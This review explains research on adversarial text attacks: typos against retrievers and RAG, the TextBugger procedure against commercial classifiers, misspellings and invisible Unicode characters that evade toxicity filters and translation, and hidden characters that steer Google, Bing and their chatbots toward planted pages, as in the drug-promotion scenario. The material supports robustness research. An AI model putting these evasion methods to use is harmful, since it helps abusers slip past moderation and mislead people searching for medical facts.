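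Measuring the drop in percentage points can make a weak model look more robust than it is, because it has fewer correct answers to lose. In the Japanese tests, wrong-key errors lowered the smallest model's score only from 35.2% to 33.1%, while the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS fell from 70.8% to 61.5%. Guessing among four choices scores 25% on average, so it is fairer to compare how much of its score above 25% each model lost, which was about a fifth for both.

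Tsuji and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting from definitions that each model had already answered correctly, and their larger models did clearly better. The difference in tasks may also matter, because matching a word to a definition takes much less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem. Together, the studies give moderate support to the idea that size helps, though this may not hold for any particular pair of models. All of these models are much smaller than current flagship models, so extending the trend to those would be a guess.

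### The information survives scrambling

A misspelling could hurt a model by removing information it needs, or by leaving that information in a form the model hasn't learned to read. Sperduti and Moreo separated these possibilities in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* by discarding the order of each word's inner letters. They kept the first and last letters in place and sorted the rest alphabetically, so "embedding" and any jumble of its inner letters became "ebddeimng".

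Different words can become identical, as "form" and "from" do. Among 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only 1,372 were affected. The researchers then hid these words in about 2.6 million sentences, and BERT picked the correct candidate 96.6% of the time. It did worst with pairs that fit the same sentences, such as "spectre" and "sceptre". The other words in each sentence were spelled correctly, so the task was easier than reading a fully scrambled page.

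The researchers also trained small BERT models from scratch, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and another on the scrambled version. On GLUE, a set of English language tasks, the ordinary model averaged 0.712 and the one trained on scrambled text averaged 0.675. With four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709, but the ordinary model was not given the same extra training, so the gap might have widened again. Even with the extra training, the second model still had difficulty judging whether sentences were grammatical.

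The context therefore supplies most of the information carried by letter order inside words. When a model trained on clean text misreads words with swapped letters, it is more likely because it has rarely seen the words in that form than because information is missing. Replacing letters is different because it removes part of the word and adds something false. The experiment used small models of an older design, so it can't show how well a current chatbot reads scrambled text.

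### How a misspelled query moves away from the right page

Search rankers have more trouble with misspellings because queries are short. Older keyword rankers, typically BM25, score a page by the query words it contains and give rare words more weight. If someone misspells the rarest word, the ranker has to rely on the others.

A vector-based ranker, also called a dense retriever, can match a query to a passage that uses different words. It stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each passage before anyone searches. When a query arrives, the ranker computes the query's vector and scores each passage by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It ranks the passages with the highest scores first.

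Suppose each list had only two numbers, the first for how much a text is about Sydney and the second for how much it is about climate. (Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) The query "sydney climate" is (0.9, 0.4). A passage on Sydney's weather is (0.8, 0.5), and one on the climate of Sweden is (0.2, 0.8). The Sydney passage scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92, and the Swedish one scores 0.50. If the searcher types "sydeny" instead, the encoder splits the word into unfamiliar tokens, and the query becomes (0.2, 0.6). The Sydney passage drops to 0.46 and the Swedish one rises to 0.52, so the wrong passage ranks first.

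In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) found the real misspelled query "sydeny climate" in MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million passages with search queries. For this query, their vector-based ranker did not place the relevant passage in its first 1,000 results.

For their main experiment, they added one random typing error to each of 6,980 queries and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all queries. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, and so on, with zero for anything below tenth. They also tested a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and each passage together and reorders the passages the vector-based ranker has found.

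| Ranker | Correct spelling | One error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 0.187 | 0.120 | −35.8% |
| Vector-based | 0.296 | 0.141 | −52.3% |
| Re-ranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | −34.0% |

The vector-based ranker lost most of its advantage over keyword matching. The re-ranker stayed ahead, but it can only reorder the 1,000 passages it receives. The vector-based ranker included the relevant passage among those 1,000 94% of the time when the spelling was correct, but only 71% of the time when there was one error.

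The losses depended heavily on which word contained the error and little on the type of error. Errors in words essential to the query caused the worst losses, while about 300 queries got slightly better results, generally because the error fell on an unimportant word. In a later experiment, the researchers excluded common function words and tried each query with ten different errors. The losses grew to 49% for BM25 and 58% for a similar vector-based ranker, probably because every error now fell on an important word.

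In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) investigated why dense retrievers return worse results for misspelled queries. In about three quarters of the misspelled queries, two or three tokens out of an average of seven differed from the original. Queries with more changed tokens had vectors further from the original query's vector and got worse results.

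They then replaced BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds each word's vector from its letters instead of splitting the word into tokens. The score on misspelled queries rose only from 0.136 to 0.159, compared with about 0.33 for correctly spelled ones. Unusual tokens are evidently part of the cause, but an encoder trained only on correctly spelled queries does badly even without them. Training on misspelled queries helped much more. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) improved on these results by also training the model to distinguish each misspelled query from other, similar queries.

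### A good spelling corrector removes most of the loss

Zhuang and Zuccon also tested real mistakes. They took 60 misspelled queries from an old AOL search log, had human annotators correct them, and judged the relevance of the passages each ranker returned. They scored the first ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for better passages nearer the top. BM25 scored 0.527 on the corrected queries and 0.212 on the misspelled ones, while their vector-based ranker fell from 0.722 to 0.283. The vector-based ranker's loss was about 61%, compared with roughly 50% on the same measure for artificial errors in two other sets of queries. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that artificial errors exaggerate the problem for search.

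Then they put a spelling corrector in front of the same vector-based ranker.

| Query sent to the ranker | 60 real queries | MS MARCO queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling | 0.722 | 0.325 |
| Misspelled | 0.283 | 0.136 |
| Misspelled, then a free rule-based corrector | 0.475 | 0.231 |
| Misspelled, then Microsoft's Bing corrector | 0.716 | 0.303 |

(The two columns use different measures, so only the figures within a column are comparable.)

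Microsoft's corrector recovered almost all of the loss on the real queries and most of it on MS MARCO. Because Bing and Google correct queries before ranking results, this recovery is the main reason not to assume that a laboratory loss of 50% or 60% applies to them. Commercial engines also use ranking signals that these rankers lack. However, the test used common, accidental errors, so it does not show how the corrector would handle misspellings chosen because correctors do not fix them.

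A weak spelling corrector can itself make search results worse. On correctly spelled MS MARCO queries, the free corrector lowered the score from 0.325 to 0.276 by changing words that were already right. A company that builds search for its own documents may have no better corrector, and its documents are likely to contain product names and technical terms that a general dictionary lacks.

### Errors in the question and in the retrieved pages

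Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they answer from documents that a ranker finds for them. A typing error in the question can cause trouble both when the ranker looks for documents and when the language model reads the question. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) describes a test of this with neighbouring-key errors in 10% or 25% of the words, as in "when does the cannes film festival takr place". The researchers made five altered versions of each question so that no result depended on a single typing error. They point out that a spelling checker takes extra computing time and can mishandle new words, such as "agentic".

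The second problem is probably smaller for a simple factual question, because a language model can use the rest of the sentence to interpret "takr place". But if the ranker has fetched the wrong documents, the model won't have the right ones even if it interprets the question correctly. Commercial systems may avoid some of these errors by having the language model write the search queries, as Google's query fan-out does. A model that has correctly interpreted a misspelled question will normally spell its own queries correctly.

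Documents can also contain errors. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that adds small errors to documents to test how they affect a RAG system. The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which makes many altered copies, keeps the most damaging ones, combines and alters them again, and repeats. Like the attacks on classifiers, it looks for the worst errors it can find, so the results don't show how often an ordinary typing error on a web page would spoil an answer.

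An altered document does harm only if the ranker still scores it as relevant enough to retrieve and the language model then misreads it. Heavy misspelling makes misreading more likely, but it also moves the passage's vector away from the query, which makes retrieval less likely. An attacker would do best with a few errors in the words that contain the answer, such as a name, and none in the words that match the question.

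A passage is also much longer than a query, so one error should move the passage's vector much less. The error might change three of seven tokens in a query but only three of a hundred in a passage. Other retrieved passages may give the same fact with correct spelling, and the model can then answer from those. The danger is greatest when only one document contains the answer, which is more likely in a company's private files than on the open web.

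## Attacks tried on commercial text-analysis and translation services

Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft all sell access to text classifiers, so a researcher with an account can attack them under the same conditions as an outside attacker. In most tests on such services, researchers chose their changes to the text rather than making them at random. In the best-known attack, researchers used the service's own scores to help choose the changes.

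### How TextBugger works

That attack is TextBugger, which Li and colleagues presented in 2019 at NDSS, a security conference. Suppose the program starts with a negative film review that the service labels correctly. It then goes through these steps:

1. Split the review into sentences and send each one to the service separately. Set aside any sentence that gets a different label from the whole review, and sort the rest by the service's confidence.
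2. Take the top sentence and remove each word in turn. The importance of word j is the fall in confidence when that word is missing: C(j) = F(w₁, …, wₘ) − F(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, wₘ), where F is the service's confidence in the original label.
3. Take the most important word, make five altered versions of it, try each in the review, and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.
4. If the sentence-vector similarity to the original review has fallen below 0.8, give up. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise move on to the next word, and then to the next sentence.

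For example, the service might rate a sentence 92% likely to be negative, 55% without the word "dreadful", and 91% without "acting". The importance scores of the two words are then 0.37 and 0.01, so the program changes "dreadful" first.

Four of the five alterations change individual characters. The program adds a space inside the word, drops an inner letter, swaps two neighbouring inner letters, or replaces a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard. It adds spaces only to words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones. The fifth alteration replaces the whole word with one of the five words whose vectors are closest to its own.

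Ranking the sentences first saves queries. For a review of ten sentences, each 20 words long, the program needs 10 queries to rank the sentences and 20 to rank the words in the top one. If changing four words is enough, and each has five versions to try, the total is about 50. TextFooler removes each word in the review in turn, so it would use 200 queries before replacing any. Li and colleagues report that altering a review took an average of 4.6 seconds on Amazon's service and 99 seconds on IBM's.

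The method depends on the confidence scores. If a service returned only "positive" or "negative", removing one word would rarely change the reply, and the program would have little to rank the words by.

### Results on film reviews

Li and colleagues used IMDB reviews to attack ten sentiment classifiers. The table shows the four from the largest companies. The last column gives the success rate of DeepWordBug, the older program, which changed 10% of the words.

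| Service | Accuracy on original reviews | TextBugger's success rate | Words changed | DeepWordBug's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 43.6% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 34.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 56.3% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 68.1% |

The average IMDB review has 216 words, so these percentages amount to about three changed words per review for Amazon's service, four for Google's, 12 for Microsoft's and 19 for IBM's. Success rates on five smaller companies' services ranged from 65.7% to 97.2%. The rate was 85.4% on fastText, a free model from Facebook.

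The attack tended to change fewer words on services that were less accurate to begin with. It changed only 1.2% of the words on Amazon's service, which was 75.3% accurate, and 1.4% on Aylien's, which was 70.0% accurate. Perhaps more of these services' correct answers were close to the decision boundary. Google's service doesn't fit this pattern. It was fairly accurate, but the attack changed few words when it succeeded, even though it failed more often than on most other services.

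The attack also worked on short reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes snippets of about 32 words, its success rate was 86.9% against Google, 98.8% against IBM, 96.8% against Microsoft and 95.7% against Amazon. The program changed between 3.8% and 4.8% of the words, which is one or two per snippet. Even when it failed to flip a label, it usually moved the score towards positive, which would matter to a company that averages scores over thousands of reviews.

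Adding a space worked best on Microsoft's and Amazon's services, and replacing a character worked best on IBM's. The program seldom replaced the whole word, so these success rates depend mostly on spelling changes. The dispute over whether swapped words keep their meaning therefore affects them much less than it affects TextFooler's.

In a successful attack on one of the researchers' own models, the program made six changes, including a surprising one from "no" to "No". Li and colleagues suspect that some models store the two forms as separate words with separate vectors, and they saw the same effect on online services.

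### Random changes hardly work

To check that the choice of words mattered, Li and colleagues changed 10% of the words in each sentence at random and tested the results on three models of their own, a simple linear classifier and two neural networks. The random changes flipped the classification of 0.8% to 2.7% of the film reviews, depending on the model. TextBugger flipped 80.2% to 95.2% and changed fewer words on most of the models.

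The comparison slightly favors TextBugger, because its attack on these models was white-box and calculated each word's importance from the model itself. Li and colleagues tested the random changes only on their own models, so the equivalent rate for the commercial services is unknown.

CheckList, a set of tests that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020, borrows a method from software testing. It alters an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and counts how often the answer changes. One test swaps two neighbouring characters in a tweet and sends both versions to the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The label changed for only a small minority of tweets. This is compatible with TextBugger's results, because the CheckList test makes one random error per tweet, while TextBugger makes as many as it needs to change the label, in the words that affect it most.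 CheckList's kind of test is useful to a company deciding whether customers' ordinary typing errors will distort its statistics. TextBugger's results are relevant when someone has a reason to fool the service deliberately.

### Attacks prepared without touching the target

Li and colleagues also used three models of their own to prepare altered texts, then sent only the finished versions to the commercial services to avoid sending a service dozens of near-identical reviews. Between 14.5% and 39.5% of these texts changed the label on the services of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.

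That is far below the rates for texts adjusted to each service, but it is enough for a spammer who posts in bulk and doesn't mind losing most of the posts. Watching for repeated probing also helps vendors less here, because attackers do the probing on their own computers.

### Whether readers still understand the text

Li and colleagues recruited 297 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to judge film reviews and online comments. Half of the texts were altered versions that had fooled a classifier, and the other half were originals. The workers labelled 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 95.5% of the originals, so the changes made almost no difference to what readers understood.

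The workers also marked anything that looked wrong. They noticed 30.1% of TextBugger's changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Added spaces were the easiest changes to spot, and replaced words the hardest. TextBugger did better with readers than most word-swapping programs, probably because online reviews and comments are already full of misspellings.

*ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack program, concludes that TextBugger's success rate is an overestimate. In the paper's tests, TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, enough that readers would almost certainly notice. It also altered nearly 98% of the web addresses in a collection of tweets, which stops the links from working.

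The gap between 59% and the single-digit figures that Li and colleagues report is too large to be chance. *ReinforceBug* used emails and tweets as well as reviews, and it used different target models. Making its competitor look bad also helped its case, while Li and colleagues had the opposite interest. The broken links are a problem for anyone sending phishing messages, though an attacker could easily set the program to leave web addresses unchanged.

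### Nine phrases on Perspective's demonstration page

Researchers have tested Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective, more publicly than any other moderation service. Perspective launched in February 2017, and on the 24th of that month Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases that its website offered as examples. They altered only the insulting words, by adding a dot or spaces between letters, doubling a letter, or swapping two letters, and tried different changes until the score dropped.

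After the changes, the nine scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%, and their average fell from 85% to 14%.

Then they kept the original spelling and added "not" to each phrase, so that it denied the insult. The average score dropped only to 76%, and the lowest was 65%. Perspective's scores evidently depended much more on particular words than on what the sentence meant, which is also why one misspelled word could lower the score so much.

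Hosseini and colleagues also observed that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings, which is consistent with the other comparisons of random and chosen changes. But a change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in another, so an attacker could compile a list of effective misspellings once and reuse it without more queries.

Hosseini and colleagues demonstrated their attack on Perspective with nine hand-picked phrases. They don't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Perspective's developers had also said the system was at an early stage of research.

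### Toxic comments on a larger scale

About a year and a half later, Li and colleagues tested such attacks more systematically. They used TextBugger against five toxicity classifiers on comments by Wikipedia editors, half of which human raters had labelled toxic and half harmless.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original comments | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
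| IBM Classifier | 85.3% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Facebook fastText | 84.3% | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

The attack on Perspective changed about three of the 55 words in an average comment, while the attack on Aylien's detector had to change nearly a third of the comment. IBM's and Facebook's products came without a toxicity model, so the researchers trained one for each on 80% of the comments. The results for these two therefore apply to models a customer might have built, rather than to a finished service.

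Li and colleagues counted a comment that Perspective scored as 22% toxic as 78% non-toxic, so their cutoff for toxicity was 50%. A newspaper that sent every comment scoring above 30% to a moderator would have flagged more of the altered comments, but also more harmless ones. Perspective's 98.7% accuracy may also be inflated. The comments came from a public competition named after its developer, Jigsaw, which may have trained the system on similar material.

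Success rates are lower for abusive comments than for film reviews. Abusive comments often contain several insults, and the program has to disguise most of them before the score falls far enough. Comments altered to fool the researchers' own models still got past Perspective between 23.1% and 38.1% of the time, without any trial queries to it.

A spelling checker placed in front of Perspective weakened TextBugger but did not stop it.

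### Changes copied from real users

Attack programs make whatever changes work best, which may differ from the changes people make. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, started from real messages instead. They sampled 2,000 messages from four public collections of English and Chinese texts: hateful tweets, British text-message spam, comments on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive posts from Chinese websites. Three annotators who read both languages judged whether each message was toxic and whether its writer had altered it to get past a filter.

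Of 1,476 toxic messages, 121 (about 8%) seemed deliberately altered. This percentage can't be used as an estimate for social media in general, because most of the collections consisted of abuse or spam. They would also be missing any messages that filters had removed.

From these messages, Wang and colleagues worked out eleven ways of changing a text. Some apply to characters, some to words and some to whole sentences, and each has an English and a Chinese version. Their test works much like CheckList's. It applies one of these changes to a toxic text and counts an error if the service no longer labels the text toxic.

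The researchers tried this on commercial moderation services from Google, Baidu and Huawei, using texts that contained abuse, malicious advertising or pornography. Up to 83.9% of the test texts exposed an error in Google's service, up to 51% in Baidu's and up to 82.5% in Huawei's. Up to 91.2% did so in models from academic research.

These are the highest rates the researchers found for each service, so the typical change was less effective. The ranking is also weak evidence of which product is best, since each company's worst case may involve a different kind of text. Baidu's service combines a neural network with a very long list of banned words, which can include known respellings. This might explain Baidu's lower peak rate, though the test doesn't confirm this.

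Even so, MTTM's result is more worrying for a platform than TextBugger's. TextBugger needs software and a stream of confidence scores, but anyone can make MTTM's changes by hand, and people had already used them in ordinary messages. Similar respellings have also got requests past chatbots' safety filters.

### Characters that readers cannot see

A careful reader could usually spot a spelling change. Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, avoided this by inserting zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen. They identified 24 in Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, that could be used in an attack. The altered text looks exactly like the original, so it automatically meets the requirement that it keep its meaning for a reader.

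One study inserted invisible characters into the negative words of hateful tweets, placing either one in the middle of each word or one between every pair of letters. The attack needed no trial queries and no knowledge of the target. The study tested the tweets on 12 text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Eleven were vulnerable, eight of them strongly.

This happens because the software has never stored the altered string, just as a fixed dictionary doesn't contain a misspelling. If that word was the hateful part of the tweet, the rest can look harmless.

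Pajola and Conti also tried the attack on Google Translate, which translated a short English death threat into Italian as "ti voglio bene", meaning "I love you". The English sentence has 16 visible characters, but the counter on the page showed 31 because the attack had put an invisible character in each of the 15 gaps between them.

A reader of the Italian could not notice the error, because the translation was fluent and the source looked normal, even to someone who could read it. The attack only works if the invisible characters reach the translation service. They survive copying and pasting and automatic processing, but retyping the sentence removes them.

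In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher and colleagues extended the idea to four kinds of hidden change. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), the attack uses look-alike characters, invisible characters, characters that control writing direction, and characters that delete others. Direction controls let Arabic or Hebrew appear within an English sentence, but an attacker can use them to store letters in one order and display them in another. A deletion character can remove a letter from the screen while the software still receives it.

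Pajola and Conti used a fixed pattern, but Boucher and colleagues searched for the best positions. Their program, much like the genetic algorithm that Cho and colleagues used on documents, repeatedly recombines altered texts and keeps the most damaging ones, within a limit on the total number of changes. The program needs only the model's outputs. Boucher and colleagues report that the attack worked on commercial systems from Google and Microsoft and on several free models, and that a few hidden changes were enough to make most of the models useless on the altered text.

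*Fact-Saboteurs* used the same technique against an automatic fact-checking system that compares claims with written evidence. The search often altered names and main verbs, which link evidence to a claim. Hiding these words caused classifier errors and later made it harder for the system to find the evidence.

### One changed word in a translation

Hidden characters exploit the way software stores text, but translation software can also make mistakes after an ordinary word change, as He, Meister and Su showed in 2020. Their method, structure-invariant testing, replaces one word in a sentence with another that fits in the same place, and translates both versions. The two translations should have nearly the same grammatical structure, so if the structures differ a lot, at least one translation is probably wrong. Using this method, they found mistranslations in Google Translate and Microsoft's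 Bing translator.

This method finds errors without a correct translation to compare against, which is its great advantage. But the replacement word has to fit the sentence but doesn't have to be a synonym, so the changed sentence can mean something different. Most of these cases therefore aren't attacks in the strict sense, and the error may even be in the translation of the original sentence. They show that changing one word can disrupt the translation of the words around it, but not how often someone trying to cause a particular mistranslation would succeed.

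There is less evidence for translation than for classifiers, partly because the damage is harder to measure. A translation can be slightly worse in many ways, and someone who reads both languages has to decide which of them matter, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong.

### People compared with programs

All of these attacks except Hosseini's used software to make the changes or choose where to make them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, crowdworkers replaced single words in film reviews by hand while a web page showed them how the classifier's output changed. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, running on the researchers' own computers. It was 93.8% accurate on IMDB reviews, somewhat better than the commercial services that Li and colleagues had attacked.

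The table compares the workers with four word-swapping programs on the same 170 reviews. The average query count includes only successful attempts that kept the original sentiment.

| Attacker | Labels flipped | Flipped reviews that kept the sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
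| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |

People needed far fewer queries than any program. But if the sentiment figure held for all their successes, only about 28% of their attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the meaning. Some of the programs' extra queries raised their success rate.

The figure of 10.9 queries also excludes those used to help the workers. The page coloured each word by its importance to the classifier, which takes roughly one query per word, or about 200 for a typical review. Workers could switch the colours off, and most people can guess the important words in a film review anyway, so a human attack takes between 11 queries and a couple of hundred.

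People were also slow, averaging 111 minutes for four reviews, or nearly half an hour each, partly because the task required at least 15 changes per review. TextBugger averaged under 100 seconds on each of the four large companies' services. Academics who work on language software also tried the task and flipped even fewer labels than the crowdworkers.

Restricting the workers to careful word swaps made the task much harder. When they could replace words without preserving the meaning, they flipped 86% of the labels. When they wrote a misleading review from scratch, they succeeded about 80% of the time. Spammers and abusive commenters can also write from scratch, so the 49% rate probably underestimates what a patient one can do against a classifier that shows its scores.

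### What the vendors did, and which results are out of date

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. Pajola and Conti informed Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft when they submitted their paper. Their results came two years after TextBugger and covered the same four companies. Whatever the companies had fixed by then, most of their services still accepted words containing invisible characters.

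TextBugger's 100% success rates against Amazon and Microsoft are for products from 2018. Li and colleagues released the paper that December, two months after Google released BERT, so the services they attacked probably used older kinds of model. Newer models generally handle misspellings better, and the same attack might well succeed less often today. But TextFooler has fooled BERT and RoBERTa by swapping words, so there is no reason to expect a success rate near zero.

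Repeating the Perspective tests would be even harder, because Jigsaw changed the system repeatedly. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, an audit from 2020, reported that Perspective had improved greatly since its launch in response to criticism, but called the implications of its own results concerning. By 2021 Perspective was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to the technology site OODA Loop. It had a major update in 2022. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) then tested it with a new set of difficult sentences and still found serious weaknesses in several categories. Those sentences tested how well Perspective handled meaning, so the results don't show whether misspelled insults still got through.

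Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and won't help customers move to another product. Researchers who already have access can repeat the 2017 and 2018 tests until the end of the year. After that, no one will be able to check the published scores, and the websites that relied on Perspective will be using other classifiers, which will need their own tests for resistance to misspelling.

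## Altered pages and queries tried on Google and Bing

An attacker who makes the same hidden change to a word in their own pages and in a person's search query can get the search engine to match the query to those pages and miss everyone else's. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tried this on Google, Bing and the two companies' chatbots in *Boosting Big Brother*.

The researchers used the same four kinds of hidden change as *Bad Characters*: look-alike characters, invisible characters, direction controls and deletion codes. With a direction control, for example, a file can contain "nap" while the reader sees "pan". They found that most browsers show traces of the deletions, so a real attacker would probably avoid deletion codes.

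### A drug name copied from a post

The researchers describe how someone could use such changes to promote an unproven drug, here called "velotrazine". The promoter sets up several websites that praise the drug and makes the same hidden change to its name wherever it appears. Once search engines have indexed the sites, the promoter advertises the drug on social media with the altered name. A reader who wants to check the claim copies the name from the post, because it is long, and pastes it into a search engine. Only the promoter's pages contain that exact string, so they come first, and the reader concludes that most of the web agrees with the post.

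Anyone who types the name by hand gets ordinary results, including any medical warnings. That limits the number of victims but also protects the promoter. Boucher points out in *All posts by Nicholas Boucher* that the planted pages are very unlikely to appear in an innocent search, so regulators may not find them. Fraudsters also plant pages under invented search terms, but an investigator who sees such a term can type it in, whereas a hidden change is lost when someone retypes the word.

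An attacker could also use hidden changes to make a document, such as a patent or a court disclosure, hard to find through search. This is easier, because it requires altering only the page and doesn't depend on what anyone searches for.

### A hundred articles in eight versions

Boucher and colleagues randomly picked 100 articles from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English that then had 224,219 articles, and published eight versions of each on their own website. One was an unaltered control. Three had an invisible character inserted between every two neighbouring characters: a zero-width space in the first, a zero-width joiner in the second and a zero-width non-joiner in the third. The fifth version replaced each character with a random look-alike, and the sixth stored the text backwards after a direction control character. The last two inserted an X followed by a backspace code in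 one and a delete code in the other.

After a year of trying, the researchers still had not managed to get all of these pages into Google's index. Bing indexed even fewer, so they launched a second copy of the site and combined the results from both.

They then sent queries through each company's API, a service that lets programs run searches. In the first test, they searched for the plain title of an article among the pages with one kind of alteration. In the second, they searched the whole site for the altered title.

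### Hiding, surfacing and disruption

The researchers used three measures. In what follows, x is the plain query, x′ is the altered one, and S(x) is the set of pages listed on the first page of results for x.

- **Hiding** is 1 if the altered page is missing from S(x), and 0 if it is there.
- **Surfacing** is 1 if the altered page is in S(x′), and 0 if it is missing.
- **Disruption** is 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|, the share of the original results that the altered query loses.

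For example, suppose the plain query returns pages A, B, C, D and E, and the altered query returns C, F, A, G and H. Two of the original five pages remain, so disruption is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The order of the results has no effect, so if the altered query returned the original five pages in reverse, disruption would be 0, even though the best result had dropped to the bottom. The quality of the results has no effect either, so disruption would still be 0.6 even if F, G and H were as useful as the pages they replaced.

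The drug promoter needs high scores for both hiding and surfacing. With disruption alone, the user gets different results, but not necessarily ones an attacker chose.

### Results on the test site

The table gives the average hiding and surfacing scores as percentages.

| Version of the page | Google: hidden | Google: surfaced | Bing: hidden | Bing: surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% |
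| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 45% | 100% | 93% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 45% | 100% | 87% |
| Look-alike characters | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% |
| Reversed text | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% |
| Backspace | 100% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Delete | 96% | 18% | 71% | 57% |

Google handled the joiner and non-joiner well, possibly because both have everyday uses in languages such as Persian and Hindi, where they control how neighbouring letters connect. The other five changes hid nearly every page from a plain search. Of these, only look-alikes and reversed text also reliably brought up the altered page when the query had the same change, so these two would suit the drug promoter.

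The researchers suspect that Google surfaced only 39% of unaltered pages because of how it handles duplicates. If Google ignores joiners and non-joiners, it has three identical copies of each article and may show only one. A random choice would show each copy a third of the time, which is close to the observed 39%, 45% and 34%.

Bing showed little sign of a defence. Plain searches missed most of the altered pages of every kind, while searches with the matching alteration usually found them, except for the backspace version. Boucher and colleagues also report each score as a difference from the unaltered control, which can make Bing look safer than it was. The surfacing score for look-alikes is 58 points above the control on Google and 27 below it on Bing. But Bing still returned the altered page 71% of the time, and its difference is negative only because it found nearly all the unaltered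 pages.

An attacker usually doesn't know which engine a victim will use, so reversed text would be the best choice. It surfaced almost every time on both Google and Bing and hid at least 79% of the pages.

The researchers repeated the tests on Elasticsearch, free software that organizations can use to search their own documents. This time they could index all of Simple Wikipedia in every version, so missing pages were not a problem. All seven changes hid practically every page. For six of them, the altered search found the altered page 99% of the time, but for the zero-width space it never did. Someone with access to a company's files could therefore hide a document from colleagues' searches, at least if the company runs the software as the researchers did.

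### Altered questions on the open web

To see whether the effect extended beyond their own site, the researchers searched the general web with 100 yes/no questions from a public collection. They made one, three, five, seven or nine hidden changes at random places in each question, but didn't test backspaces. The table shows disruption with nine changes, relative to the plain question.

| Hidden change | Google | Bing |
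|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 86% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21% | 61% |
| Delete | 66% | 90% |
| Zero-width space | 68% | 87% |
| Look-alike characters | 77% | 88% |
| Direction controls | 99% | 98% |

The pattern was the same as on the test site. Google mostly resisted the joiner and non-joiner, while Bing resisted none of the changes. Direction controls did the most damage, and three of them replaced about 90% of the results on Google. One or two changes of the other kinds had less effect, probably because a random change often lands in a word that matters little to the search. A pasted drug name has no other words for the engine to match, so one change there could do more harm than one in a full question.

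Most of the pages that replaced the original results were ordinary. Among 26,404 new results from the two engines, Wikipedia appeared 1,351 times and the research-sharing site ResearchGate 1,132 times. The researchers weren't looking for malicious pages, and nobody had planted any for these questions.

But some of the new results were strange. Bing returned one document 121 times, for 74 queries, and its text was broken into single letters. It returned a damaged NASA file on airborne particles for 59 queries. These results all came from queries with direction controls. Bing seems to have read the altered words as strings of separate letters and matched them to the few web pages written that way.

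### Different sources from the chatbots

Boucher and colleagues then gave the article titles, plain and altered, to Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard. They started a new conversation for each title so that earlier titles couldn't influence the reply, and used the disruption measure to compare the web pages the replies cited.

Reversed text changed all the cited sources on both chatbots. Look-alikes changed 93% on Bing and 100% on Bard. Invisible characters and deletions changed only 18% to 35% on Bing and 23% to 40% on Bard. Both leave the original letters in the right order, with extra codes in between, so a language model is more likely to recognize the word.

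The wording of the replies also changed. The researchers scored the similarity of two replies by how many short character sequences they share. Similarity fell by 85% to 94% for look-alikes and reversed text. For the other changes, it fell by 30% to 40% on Bing and 52% to 62% on Bard.

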